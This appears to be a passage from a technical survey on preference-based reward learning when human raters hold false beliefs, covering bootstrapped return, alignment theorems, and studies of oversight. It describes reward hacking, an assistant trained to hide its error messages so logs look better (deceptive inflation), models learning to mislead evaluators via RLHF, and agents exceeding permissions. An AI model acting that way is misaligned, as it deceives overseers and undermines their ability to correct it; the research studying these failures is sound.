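The tea drinker and the coffee drinker give the same feedback only until the drink appears. Someone who wants coffee will dislike a clip where the robot presses *a* and the person then gets tea, whatever they believed about the button. Marklund and Van Roy build on this with a method that assumes a person choosing between two segments uses their goals to judge what happens in each, and their beliefs only to predict what comes next. A learner that keeps the two separate can recover the goals without working out T_H.

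### Three scores for a segment

Models of comparison give each segment a score. If s_T is the last state of the segment, the three main candidates are

partial return = Σ R(s, a)

cumulative advantage = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

bootstrapped return = Σ R(s, a) + V(s_T)

where the sums run over the steps of the segment. The standard comparison formula uses partial return. With any of the three scores, the probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(score₁ − score₂), which is called the logit choice rule. Cumulative advantage is the regret of Knox and colleagues with the sign reversed. Bootstrapped return adds the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, and this V doesn't have to be accurate or assume that the agent acts optimally.

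### The treasure and the wall

Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example also works on a single row of eight squares. The robot starts on the second square, and the treasure, worth 10, is on the seventh. Each step reduces the reward by 1. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the first square. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to the fourth. One person knows that there is a wall at the left end. Another thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the eighth square, one step from the treasure.

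The left end is really six steps from the treasure, so the first person values it at 4. The second thinks it is two steps away and values it at 8. Both value the fourth square at 7.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either person | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, knows about the wall | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, expects to wrap around | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, knows about the wall | 3 | 5 |
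| Bootstrapped return, expects to wrap around | 7 | 5 |

Under partial return, both people prefer clip A because it is shorter, which is implausible for someone who knows about the wall. Under the other two scores, the preference depends on each person's belief.

Suppose the person who expects to wrap around judges segments by cumulative advantage. A learner that assumes partial return then incorrectly treats the advantages as rewards. Pushing left at the left end has an advantage of 0, because the person thinks it is the best move there. A step right from either of the first two squares has an advantage of −2. Under this learned reward, walking from the left end to the treasure earns a total of −4 and pushing against the wall earns 0, so the trained robot pushes forever. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage and models the wall correctly produces the same behaviour.

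Now suppose the person judges by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes this too. It compares a clip of the robot walking from the third square to the fourth with one of it walking from the second to the fourth. Both clips end on the same square, so V cancels. Either person chooses the shorter clip 73% of the time, which means that a step costs 1. The person who expects to wrap around also chooses clip A over clip B 88% of the time, a margin of 2, so

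[−1 + V(left end)] − [−2 + V(fourth square)] = 2.

This person therefore values the left end 1 point more than the fourth square. By the same calculation, the person who knows about the wall values the left end 3 points less than the fourth square. The learner infers the same penalty per step from both people but a different V from each. Engineers can then discard V and train the robot on R with the true dynamics.

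The false belief doesn't distort R because V has a separate, freely adjustable number for every state. The learner can explain a preference for the left end by raising V there, and comparisons between segments that end in the same state stop it from explaining the preference by a higher reward for steps to the left. With only one number per state in V, the learner estimates 49 numbers on a 7-by-7 grid instead of GeReL's 9,604. V can also account for false expectations about how the agent will act, which Dandekar and colleagues model explicitly.

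### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result from two axioms about preferences between segments and between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over infinite trajectories.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries, so that they prefer the lottery with the higher expected total reward.
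- **Alignment.** The person imagines that some policy and some dynamics generate the future. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with that segment and continues as they imagine.

The imagined policy and dynamics can be completely wrong. By the theorem, some pair (R, V) reproduces the person's preferences between segments, and in every such pair, R represents their preferences between lotteries. A learner that fits all the preferences between segments therefore can't end up with the wrong goals.

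The proof uses segments that end in the same state, so V cancels. It finds the best and worst steps, then compares a long run of any other step with a long mixture of those two. If the run is as good as a mixture with 80% best steps, the step's reward lies 80% of the way from the worst to the best. These comparisons determine R up to scale and an added constant.

The constant is harmless when every trajectory is infinite. But Knox and colleagues point out that in a task that can end early, adding a constant to every reward may change the best policy, for instance to one that avoids the goal. An engineer who applies the learned reward to such a task should therefore not assume that the reward after the end is zero.

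The alignment axiom also requires the imagined future to have a unique long-run distribution, meaning that the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state can't depend on where it starts. The axiom therefore excludes people who think that different segments can lead to permanently different futures. If someone believes that a fall destroys the robot and that an intact robot would earn 1 point a day forever, the loss from a fall has no limit, and no finite V can represent it. The edge path, where a walk ends at the goal or in a fall, satisfies the axiom only if both endings lead to the same final state, in which nothing more happens. Since the requirement applies to the imagined future, it also excludes someone who wrongly believes that a minor mistake is permanent.

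### Two people who share a goal but not a belief

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want the robot to go to the top-right corner and stay there, so that corner has a reward of 1 and every other square has 0. Both think the robot gets closer to the goal 90% of the time and otherwise stays put. The second also thinks the robot can leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and so places a high value on the other corners too.

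The clips were short random walks, and the simulated people chose between them using the logit rule and bootstrapped return. The learner fitted a reward and a value for each of the 25 squares. It recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. When the two clips in a pair never ended on the same square, reducing the root-mean-square error to 0.1 took about 15,000 comparisons, with the learned rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

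Fifteen thousand preferences is a lot of data for estimating 50 unknown numbers. In Knox and colleagues' study, 50 people supplied 1,812 usable preferences, or about 36 each. At that rate, collecting 15,000 would take more than 400 people, who would probably hold different beliefs that a single V couldn't represent.

Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. When the end states differ greatly in value, the choice depends mostly on them. If one clip is ahead by 8 points because of where it ends, an extra point of reward raises its chance of being chosen only from 99.97% to 99.99%. If the end states are equally good, the same point raises it from 50% to 73%.

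Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when the values people assigned to end states were large. Comparing clips that end in the same state would also let a designer pool feedback from people with different beliefs, because each person's value for that state cancels out of the comparison.

Having the clips share their first state as well is less useful. In a deterministic environment, potential shaping with γ = 1 changes a clip's total reward by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If both clips in every pair share both states, this change cancels, so the choices can't rule out any such shaping. The shaping does no harm in the same environment but could mislead the agent in a new layout where the same actions lead elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses pairs of whole trajectories that share both states, because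 the usual preference models then agree if the dynamics are deterministic. A designer who wants to use the reward in other layouts should compare clips that start in different states.

### Which learner works for which person

A learner may be wrong about how the person scores trajectory segments. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether such a learner, given unlimited data and knowledge of the true dynamics, would still find a reward that agrees with the person's preferences.

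| Person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, true or false beliefs | No | No | Yes |

If the person judges by partial return, the bootstrapped learner can set V to zero everywhere, but the cumulative-advantage learner can fail. In one example, staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, while leaving gives zero reward but leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of −1. Someone who judges one-step clips by their reward alone slightly prefers the clip in which the agent leaves. The learner then rates leaving as the better decision, and the trained agent leaves.

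If the person judges by cumulative advantage and has true beliefs, all three learners succeed. Using the advantages as rewards lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

If the person judges by bootstrapped return, the partial-return learner can fail even when the person's values are accurate. Suppose one action earns a reward of 0 and ends the clip in a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and ends the clip in a state worth −1. The person scores the clips 1 and −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner assigns the first action the higher reward.

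The bootstrapped learner does at least as well as the others in every row. It fails only when the rater has false beliefs and judges by cumulative advantage, so a designer with misinformed raters needs to know how common it is for them to judge that way.

### An accident that did not happen

Someone who judges by cumulative advantage evaluates an action by where they think it should lead, even if the clip shows it leading somewhere else. The person who expects the robot to wrap around finds nothing wrong with pushing left at the wall, although the clip shows the robot going nowhere. With bootstrapped return, beliefs matter only through the last state, so it accounts for only one of the three routes by which a false belief can affect feedback, the forecast of what happens after the clip.

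Comparing clips with the same end state helps with people who judge outcomes, but it doesn't protect against the false beliefs of people who judge decisions. Suppose the rater who fears the edge watches one clip of the robot safely crossing the edge to the goal and another of it taking the detour. The clips' bootstrapped returns are 8 and 4, so the model predicts that the rater chooses the edge 98% of the time. If the rater instead marks the robot down for risking a fall, they choose the detour. Both clips end at the goal, so V cancels, and the learner can fit the choice only by changing R. It again infers the edge penalty of 36.7.

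Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding another adjustable number for the starting state. This would account for someone who compares the outcome with the best they thought possible from that state. It wouldn't account for the imagined fall, which belongs to a particular step in the middle of the clip. For that, the learner would need an adjustable number for every state and action. R already provides one, so in an environment without chance, the learner could not use clips to tell the two apart.

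The model also keeps V fixed while the person watches, although a clip of the robot bumping into the wall might correct the belief that the row wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy mention modelling such changes as a possible extension. They also assume that the reward depends on a state the learner can observe. A person may keep track of something else, and the learner would then have to infer both what that is and how much the person values it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, lists this as an open problem.

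### What people's choices look like

The best evidence on how people score segments comes from the delivery game in Knox and colleagues' study, where a van drives across a grid to a destination. They measured how badly each model predicted people's choices, using average log loss. Guessing at random scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. They also fitted a more flexible score with a separate weight for each part:

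score = −0.53 · V(first state) + 1.0 · (partial return) + 0.94 · V(last state).

This scored 0.55. In this game, bootstrapped return would give the first state a weight of 0, and cumulative advantage would give it −1. Both would give a weight of 1 to the last state and to the rewards in the clip. People weighted the last state almost as much as the rewards, which is good evidence against partial return. Their weight on the first state was about halfway between those of the other two models. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from these choices, regret did at least as well as a bootstrapped return with accurate values.

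The researchers had taught these people the rules, so they weren't misinformed. The moves also involved no chance, so bad luck couldn't spoil a good decision, nor good luck rescue a bad one. The data therefore can't show whether people penalise accidents that could have happened but didn't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) leaves the bootstrapped model to future work. It seems no one has published a test of that model on people with false beliefs.

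In the experiment with Elfie, beliefs about slipping had an effect, which suggests that the model shouldn't be applied to plans. Under the model, they should have had none, because all the routes were meant to end at the cookie and V would cancel. Presumably people imagined slips along the way.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a similar score to train an agent directly from comparisons of segments, without learning a reward function. The score adds a noisy estimate of how well the agent would do if it kept following its current policy. Assmus et al. argue that people can often extrapolate the behaviour they are watching even if they don't know the best policy, which they would need to know to judge regret. But the method only assumes that the error in this estimate is limited and doesn't try to infer the error, so a false belief would still affect the agent's training.

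### Treating means as ends

A learner that leaves out V can learn a badly wrong reward even if the person's beliefs are true. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state. If the learner assumes partial return and gives each state a reward, then with unlimited data and enough different comparisons, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The learner then rewards states that are useful for reaching a goal as if they were goals.

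This rewards the agent for being where the person wants it, which can be harmful, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. Suppose an agent in a waiting room has a 1% chance of getting out each time it tries. It then reaches a doorway, where the reward is −1 per step, and can either stay there or go on to a prize worth 100. After the prize it returns to the waiting room. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average reward of 0.97 per step.

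Now suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. The doorway is valuable because it leads to the prize, so its learned reward is about 1.9. Moving on earns an average learned reward of only 1.0, because the agent then spends nearly all its time in the waiting room. The agent therefore stays in the doorway and loses 1 point of true reward per step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, causes this failure if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again.

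In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A similar problem could arise with an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the learned reward is high for steps toward shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep collecting it.

Advantages are safer as rewards because they subtract the value of the state the agent is leaving, so the agent can't keep collecting the value of a useful state by staying there. But this protection is fragile. Marklund and colleagues report that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantages.

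A bootstrapped learner avoids this problem only if it separates reward from value almost perfectly. In the doorway example, mixing about 2% of the value into the learned reward would be enough to make the agent stay. On the 5-by-5 grid, the learned reward still had an error of 0.1 after 15,000 comparisons, and Marklund and Van Roy don't report how much of that error was value mistaken for reward.

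## False beliefs about what the agent can do and what it did

The V in a bootstrapped return also depends on what the rater expects of the agent. That expectation can be wrong even if the rater understands the environment perfectly. A rater may know that the ground by the edge is firm and still prefer the detour because they think the agent is clumsy.

### Faulty wheels and bad steering

A clumsy agent might have unreliable motors. If they carry out a random action instead of the chosen one with probability ε, then choosing action a leads to state s′ with probability

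(1 − ε) · T(s′ | s, a) + ε · [average of T(s′ | s, b) over all actions b].

These are ordinary transition probabilities, so a rater who is wrong about ε has a wrong T_H, and the methods for estimating T_H apply unchanged. The action-intent prior, for example, can represent the rater's belief about ε exactly.

A rater may instead think that the motors work but the agent will choose badly. Their T_H is then correct, and the error is in the policy π that they imagine. They value a state by averaging over the actions they expect, instead of taking the best one:

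V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a), summing over all actions a.

Suppose Carla and Dev both expect the agent on the firm edge path to go off the edge tile one time in three. Carla thinks a faulty wheel will throw it off, while Dev thinks the wheels are fine but the agent will steer off. Both value standing on the edge tile at −27.7, so a clip that stops there looks equally bad to both.

Carla and Dev disagree once the agent continues to the goal. Carla thinks the agent was lucky, so if she judges decisions, she still prefers the detour. Dev thinks it chose better than he expected, so he gives the last step an advantage of 9 − (−27.7) = 36.7. This cancels what he deducted for stepping onto the tile, and he now prefers the edge path by 8 to 4.

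As in the regret model of Knox and colleagues, this happens on every completed walk if the rater thinks each move has only one possible result. Showing people two whole walks from the same start therefore removes the effect of Dev's belief but not the effect of Carla's.

### Preferences under an imagined policy

Dandekar and colleagues model beliefs like Dev's. In their model, people compare segments by cumulative advantage and compute Q and V from the policy they imagine the agent will follow after training. The usual regret model is the special case in which people imagine a perfect agent.

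Raters who assume the agent will act perfectly don't always give the best feedback. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or enter a state where its next choice either wins or loses one point. A rater who expects perfect play prefers the risky option. If the trained agent will pick the losing move more than half the time, following that preference gives it an average score below 0. A rater who underestimates a good agent prefers the safe option, which keeps the agent from winning the point.

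Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about the agent's abilities as the one that would lead a person to give the preferences that train the best policy, over a fixed and finite set of pairs. With unlimited noiseless preferences and an agent that can learn any policy, the ideal belief is that the agent will act optimally. Otherwise, it may be that the agent will act less than optimally. They use the ideal only as a reference point and don't propose calculating it.

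Suppose the rater's Q differs from the ideal by δ for one action in one state. Their theorem is

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ).

The error can make the agent swap its best action for another only if the two were within δ of each other in value, so the agent loses at most δ on each visit to the state. Discounted visits add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A one-point error can therefore lose the agent up to 10 or 100 points, but the loss is that large only if the agent is in that state at every step. A tighter bound weights the error by the share of discounted time the agent spends in the state. If that share is 2% and γ is 0.99, a one-point error loses the agent at most 2 points.

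Even the tighter bound can be far above the actual loss. Dev's error about stepping onto the edge tile is 36.7 and the agent faces that choice once, so the bound allows a loss of 36.7. The agent loses only 4, by taking the detour.

The theorem assumes that people compare single steps without noise, and that the agent stores a separate choice for each state and respects every preference. With a neural network, an error about one state can change behaviour in others, so the bound no longer applies. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest δ into the formula. This seems safe only if no state has more than one error. If the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 9, errors of 0.6 in opposite directions can reverse their ranking, and the agent then loses 1 on each visit instead of 0.6.

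### Believed and actual noise on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters who misjudge an agent's reliability. On a 7-by-7 grid, two cliff squares lay on the straight line between the start and the goal. The agent took a random action with probability ε, which represented any limit on its abilities. The simulated rater assumed the agent would follow the best policy for a noise level that could differ from the real one. The table gives the average return after training, with γ = 0.7.

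| Noise the rater believes in | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the real noise was 0.5, raters who expected a perfect agent taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell. But the correct belief had a large advantage only when the agent had no noise. At a real noise of 0.3, its result was 0.37 better than that of the belief in a perfect agent, and their 95% intervals overlap.

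Feedback did not consistently get worse as the belief moved away from the truth in other cells. In every column, including the one where 0.1 was correct, raters who believed the noise was 0.1 did worse than raters who expected a perfect agent. When the agent had no noise, raters who believed the noise was 0.5 did about as well as those who believed it was 0.1 and clearly better than those who believed it was 0.3.

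The source of the differences between rows is also unclear. The training walks all began on the same square and ended at the goal or a cliff, so if raters had compared whole walks, the imagined policy would have cancelled out, as it did for Dev. Presumably they compared shorter segments, or the simulation counted the noise as part of each move's result.

### The driving videos

Dandekar and colleagues tried to change what people believed about a driver, rather than about the ground as in the trial with Elfie. They recruited 259 participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

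Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but the car drove faster in one clip of each pair and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. After quality checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to get three groups of 46.

People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about two times in three, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving). The study therefore supports a difference between the effects of the two videos, but can't show which one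 changed people's answers.

These results use only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues excluded the rest because, in their experience, low confidence on online platforms often reflects rushed or inattentive answering. That is a reasonable worry, but the videos may have affected confidence too. Someone who has just watched a crash might become very sure about the cautious clips and less sure about the fast ones. Dropping their less confident answers would then make the group look more cautious than it was. The researchers call their analysis conservative because they used strict statistical tests, but these don't correct for this kind of selection. The paper doesn't report a comparison that includes every answer, which would help.

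The study also doesn't show which belief changed. A car that drifts across lanes may have bad steering or a bad driver, so some participants may have reasoned like Carla and others like Dev. Participants also listed the skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 scored the answers of those who had seen the crash as more worried about safety. This suggests that their view of the car had changed, although anyone asked to improve a car they had just seen crash would probably mention safety.

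### Beliefs about what already happened

People can also be wrong about what the agent has done. The earlier example of a software assistant that hides its error messages comes from Lang and colleagues, who work out what a learner can still infer in such cases. In their model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log, and assigns a probability to every course of events that could have produced it. The rater then compares observations by their expected return under those probabilities.

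Suppose the assistant can install a program openly or with error messages hidden, and succeeds half the time either way. Success is worth 7 to the user, failure is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. Hiding messages subtracts 1 from the value of either outcome. Whenever the log doesn't show whether the assistant hid messages, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it did.

| Log | What may have happened | True return | Return the user expects |
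|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Open or hidden installation worked | 7 or 6 | 6.9 |
| Error | Open installation failed | −5 | −5 |
| Blank | Nothing, or a hidden failure | 0 or −6 | −0.6 |

Installing openly is worth 1 on average and looks worth 0.95 to the human. Hiding messages is worth 0 but looks worth 3.15, because failures leave a blank log. A learner that treats the feedback as accurate therefore trains the assistant to hide messages.

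Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. For example, a user who distrusts silent installations may end up with an assistant that prints long logs the user doesn't want. They prove that if no truly optimal policy looks best to the rater, an agent following the best-looking policy does at least one of these things. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same observation.

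A learner that knows the user's probabilities can do better. It doesn't need to know where they come from, so it makes no difference whether the user fills in the gaps with a false T_H or with general distrust of the assistant. But some ambiguity can remain. In the example, the feedback on successful logs reveals only that

0.9 · (value of open success) + 0.1 · (value of hidden success) = 6.9.

The true values, 7 and 6, satisfy this equation, and so do 6 and 15. With the second pair, the assistant should hide its messages. In general, the feedback can't rule out a change to the returns if some reward function can produce it and it averages to zero under the user's beliefs for every observation.

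In four simulated settings, a learner that ignored the missing information never found the best policy. A learner that knew the user's beliefs found it in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the returns were still ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Like the bound by Hong and colleagues, this result depends on ruling out ties first.

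### Describing a belief by its features

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs by features, meaning properties that matter to the person. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature, and the person has a believed strength, so

true return = Σ (true strength × reward), and feedback = Σ (believed strength × reward),

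where both sums run over the features. The learner has to know the features and both sets of strengths. Only the rewards are unknown.

This also covers people who see everything but misunderstand it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one piece. If they rate that piece 2, and the learner knows from other ratings that valid code is worth 2 to them, the learner can infer that they thought the code was valid. But if the person never notices any security holes, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind them, and the learner might even reward them.

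A rating of one more piece of code can fix this. Suppose this piece is also valid and has a hole, but the person notices the hole and rates the code −3. The learner can then infer that a hole is worth −5 and lower its estimate for the first piece from 2 to −3. A learner that assumed the person notices everything would have ratings of 2 and −3 for the same features, fit their average, and infer a penalty of only 2.5.

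No ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the person believes they see in the various observations. In practice, this means people have to notice every kind of harm at least sometimes. The learner also has to know when they do, which is probably the harder requirement.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a person's features and beliefs exactly, so they look for a belief model that can replace the true one. One belief model covers another if, for every reward the other allows, it can reproduce both the true returns and the feedback. If a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, a learner can use it and still infer the right returns. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

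In one example, a hand and a button are on a 2-by-2 grid, and the rater, looking from below, can't tell which row each is in. The rater wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A model that allows a separate reward for pressing in each arrangement covers this rater, but the learner could then reward pressing in one arrangement and punish it in the mirror image, which looks identical from below. Requiring equal rewards for mirrored and rotated scenes removes this ambiguity, and the model still covers the rater.

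Covering doesn't solve the drinks machine problem. A model that covers both the person who thinks *a* makes tea and the person who thinks it makes coffee can explain the same request in both ways, so it must be ambiguous. The method helps when the learner's uncertainty is about how to describe a belief, but much less when it is about which of two opposite beliefs the person has.

To build a covering model, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. To imitate the person's beliefs, engineers could prompt the same model to read trajectories as a typical human evaluator would, or use an earlier and weaker version of it. They would use the imitation to fit rewards to the person's ratings, then apply those rewards to the full model's reading of each trajectory. This works only if the imitation overlooks what the person overlooks, which Lang and Forré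 call the most speculative part and haven't tested. For example, a prompt might change what the model writes without changing what its activations contain.

### People judging software agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both measured what effects people expect a software agent's actions to have and learned a reward function from those people's feedback. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people approve an agent's actions or check its work.

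In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, which often looked harmless on their own. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the actions broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices a few steps earlier.

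| What participants saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, so missing information caused many of the errors they made with the short description. Even with all the facts in the full log, people approved about a third of the forbidden actions. They may have failed to work out the consequence, or they may not have read the log closely. Stating the consequence isolates the first problem, but the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero.

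People can approve an agent's action while correctly understanding its consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent, which tried 7 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that wrote its own permission rules, 148 attempts at these actions went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Some may have misunderstood the actions and others may have welcomed the extra help, and a reward learner would need to distinguish these cases.

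Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The participants readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last of their three small studies, a new display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. A learner that keeps only confident feedback, as in the analysis of the driving videos, could therefore keep many of these mistakes.

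Training on such judgements can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators approved a language model's answers more often after it was trained on human feedback, although the answers were not correct more often. They also accepted wrong answers more often. Those who judged programs could run their own tests but had only ten minutes for each program, so they lacked time more than access.

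*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference learning. Thirty raters watched pairs of videos in which two agents tried to repair harm that an agent had caused on a computer, such as sending a spam email. They described in their own words what each agent had done to reduce the harm, then chose the agent that had acted as it should. A learner could compare these descriptions with the agents' actions to find out where a rater was mistaken about what happened, but not what the rater expected to happen next.

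## Correcting the rater's belief or changing the question

Most of the methods so far leave the rater's belief unchanged and try to account for it. A designer can also try to correct the belief before asking for feedback, or ask a question whose answer depends less on it.

### Telling raters and showing them

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about limits of the agent that aren't obvious, for example that a car can't turn as sharply as most. They warn that this only works if raters can understand the information.

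People who are told about road conditions may not work out how those conditions affect a car. In a study by Gong, participants watched a simulated self-driving car brake under normal conditions, then learned that it was now driving in sleet and chose the clip that matched how they expected it to brake. Twelve of 14 expected the car to slow down effectively, which it couldn't do on the slippery road. In the trial with Elfie, by contrast, participants read a direct statement of whether she could slip, and their ratings moved by roughly a standard deviation. A designer should therefore probably tell raters that the brakes will barely slow the car, instead of leaving them to work it out from the weather.

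Dandekar and colleagues also suggest showing raters the current agent's behaviour between rounds of feedback. Their study suggests that a single video can shift preferences, and the designer only has to run the agent and record it. But the current agent may be much clumsier than the final one. A rater who watches an early version steer off the edge has good reason to prefer the detour, and an agent trained on that preference may never learn to use the edge path.

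If a video can shift preferences, a designer can use one to get the answers they want. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the clips are representative of the agent's behavior. Showing an unfiltered sample is calibration, but leaving out the failures makes it manipulation.

This rule suits beliefs about the agent better than beliefs about the environment. The rater who fears the edge needs to see about ten safe crossings to change their mind. If the agent crosses the edge in one walk out of 20, a representative sample would have to contain about 200 walks. The designer could instead show only the crossings, as long as they include every crossing that ended in a fall. This exaggerates how often the agent goes near the edge but accurately shows how dangerous the edge is.

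Even then, watching the agent live may not work, because a cautious rater can stop it before it crosses. A rater who stops it nine times in ten would need about 100 attempts to see ten crossings. Each stop also teaches the learner that edges are bad, so the attempts become rarer. Recorded crossings avoid this because the rater can't interrupt them.

According to research on risk that Shaheen and colleagues cite, beliefs also often resist contrary evidence. A rater who sees a robot cross safely ten times may decide that this robot has unusually good grip and still expect the next robot to fall. Shaheen and colleagues leave to future work whether watching an agent corrects false beliefs about the dynamics.

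### Asking once the outcome is known

Liang and colleagues use a method they call hindsight simulation for their shopping chatbots. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result of the purchase. The evaluator compares two such interactions only after this step. Simulating the results avoids exposing real people to bad purchases.

The real value of a purchase was scored from −1 to 1. A product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored −0.71, and one trained with hindsight scored 0.18.

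Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their product had the feature they needed. Buyers could also return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after (1–5) | Real value | Share returning the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

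The two chatbots' ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a designer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence that hindsight training helps people, although a language model provided all the training feedback. To check that model, Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The model matched the majority in all ten, but a model that agrees with the majority only three times in four would also match in all ten about 6% of the time.

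The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. The chatbot can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't influence the simulated result, because the conversation isn't part of the simulator's input. The simulator's mistakes therefore give the chatbot no incentive to deceive. When Liang and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model a tenth of the size, the real value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

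How much a bad simulator harms reward learning depends on what the learner records. Suppose a rater compares the edge path with the detour on firm ground by watching a simulator play out each plan, and the simulator wrongly assumes a 10% chance of slipping. In 90% of comparisons, the rater sees a safe crossing, and in 98% of those they choose the edge path. In the rest, they see a fall and choose the detour, so they choose the edge path 88% of the time overall. A learner that records only the chosen plan infers an edge penalty of about 2, when the true penalty is zero. A learner that also records the simulated walks can attribute the extra detour choices to the falls, so it need not infer an edge penalty.

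Recording only the plan can be dangerous even if the simulator is right. If the risk of falling really is 10%, the edge path is worth −3 and the detour 4. The rater still chooses the edge path 88% of the time, because each fall makes that path lose only one comparison, however bad the fall is. In the shopping experiment, a product mostly either had the feature or didn't, so this problem probably had little effect.

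Hindsight also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the steps after that can change the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −100 and 10, the rater has to see 66 steps before this limit drops below one point. The limit is a worst case, and a walk that has ended has no unseen steps.

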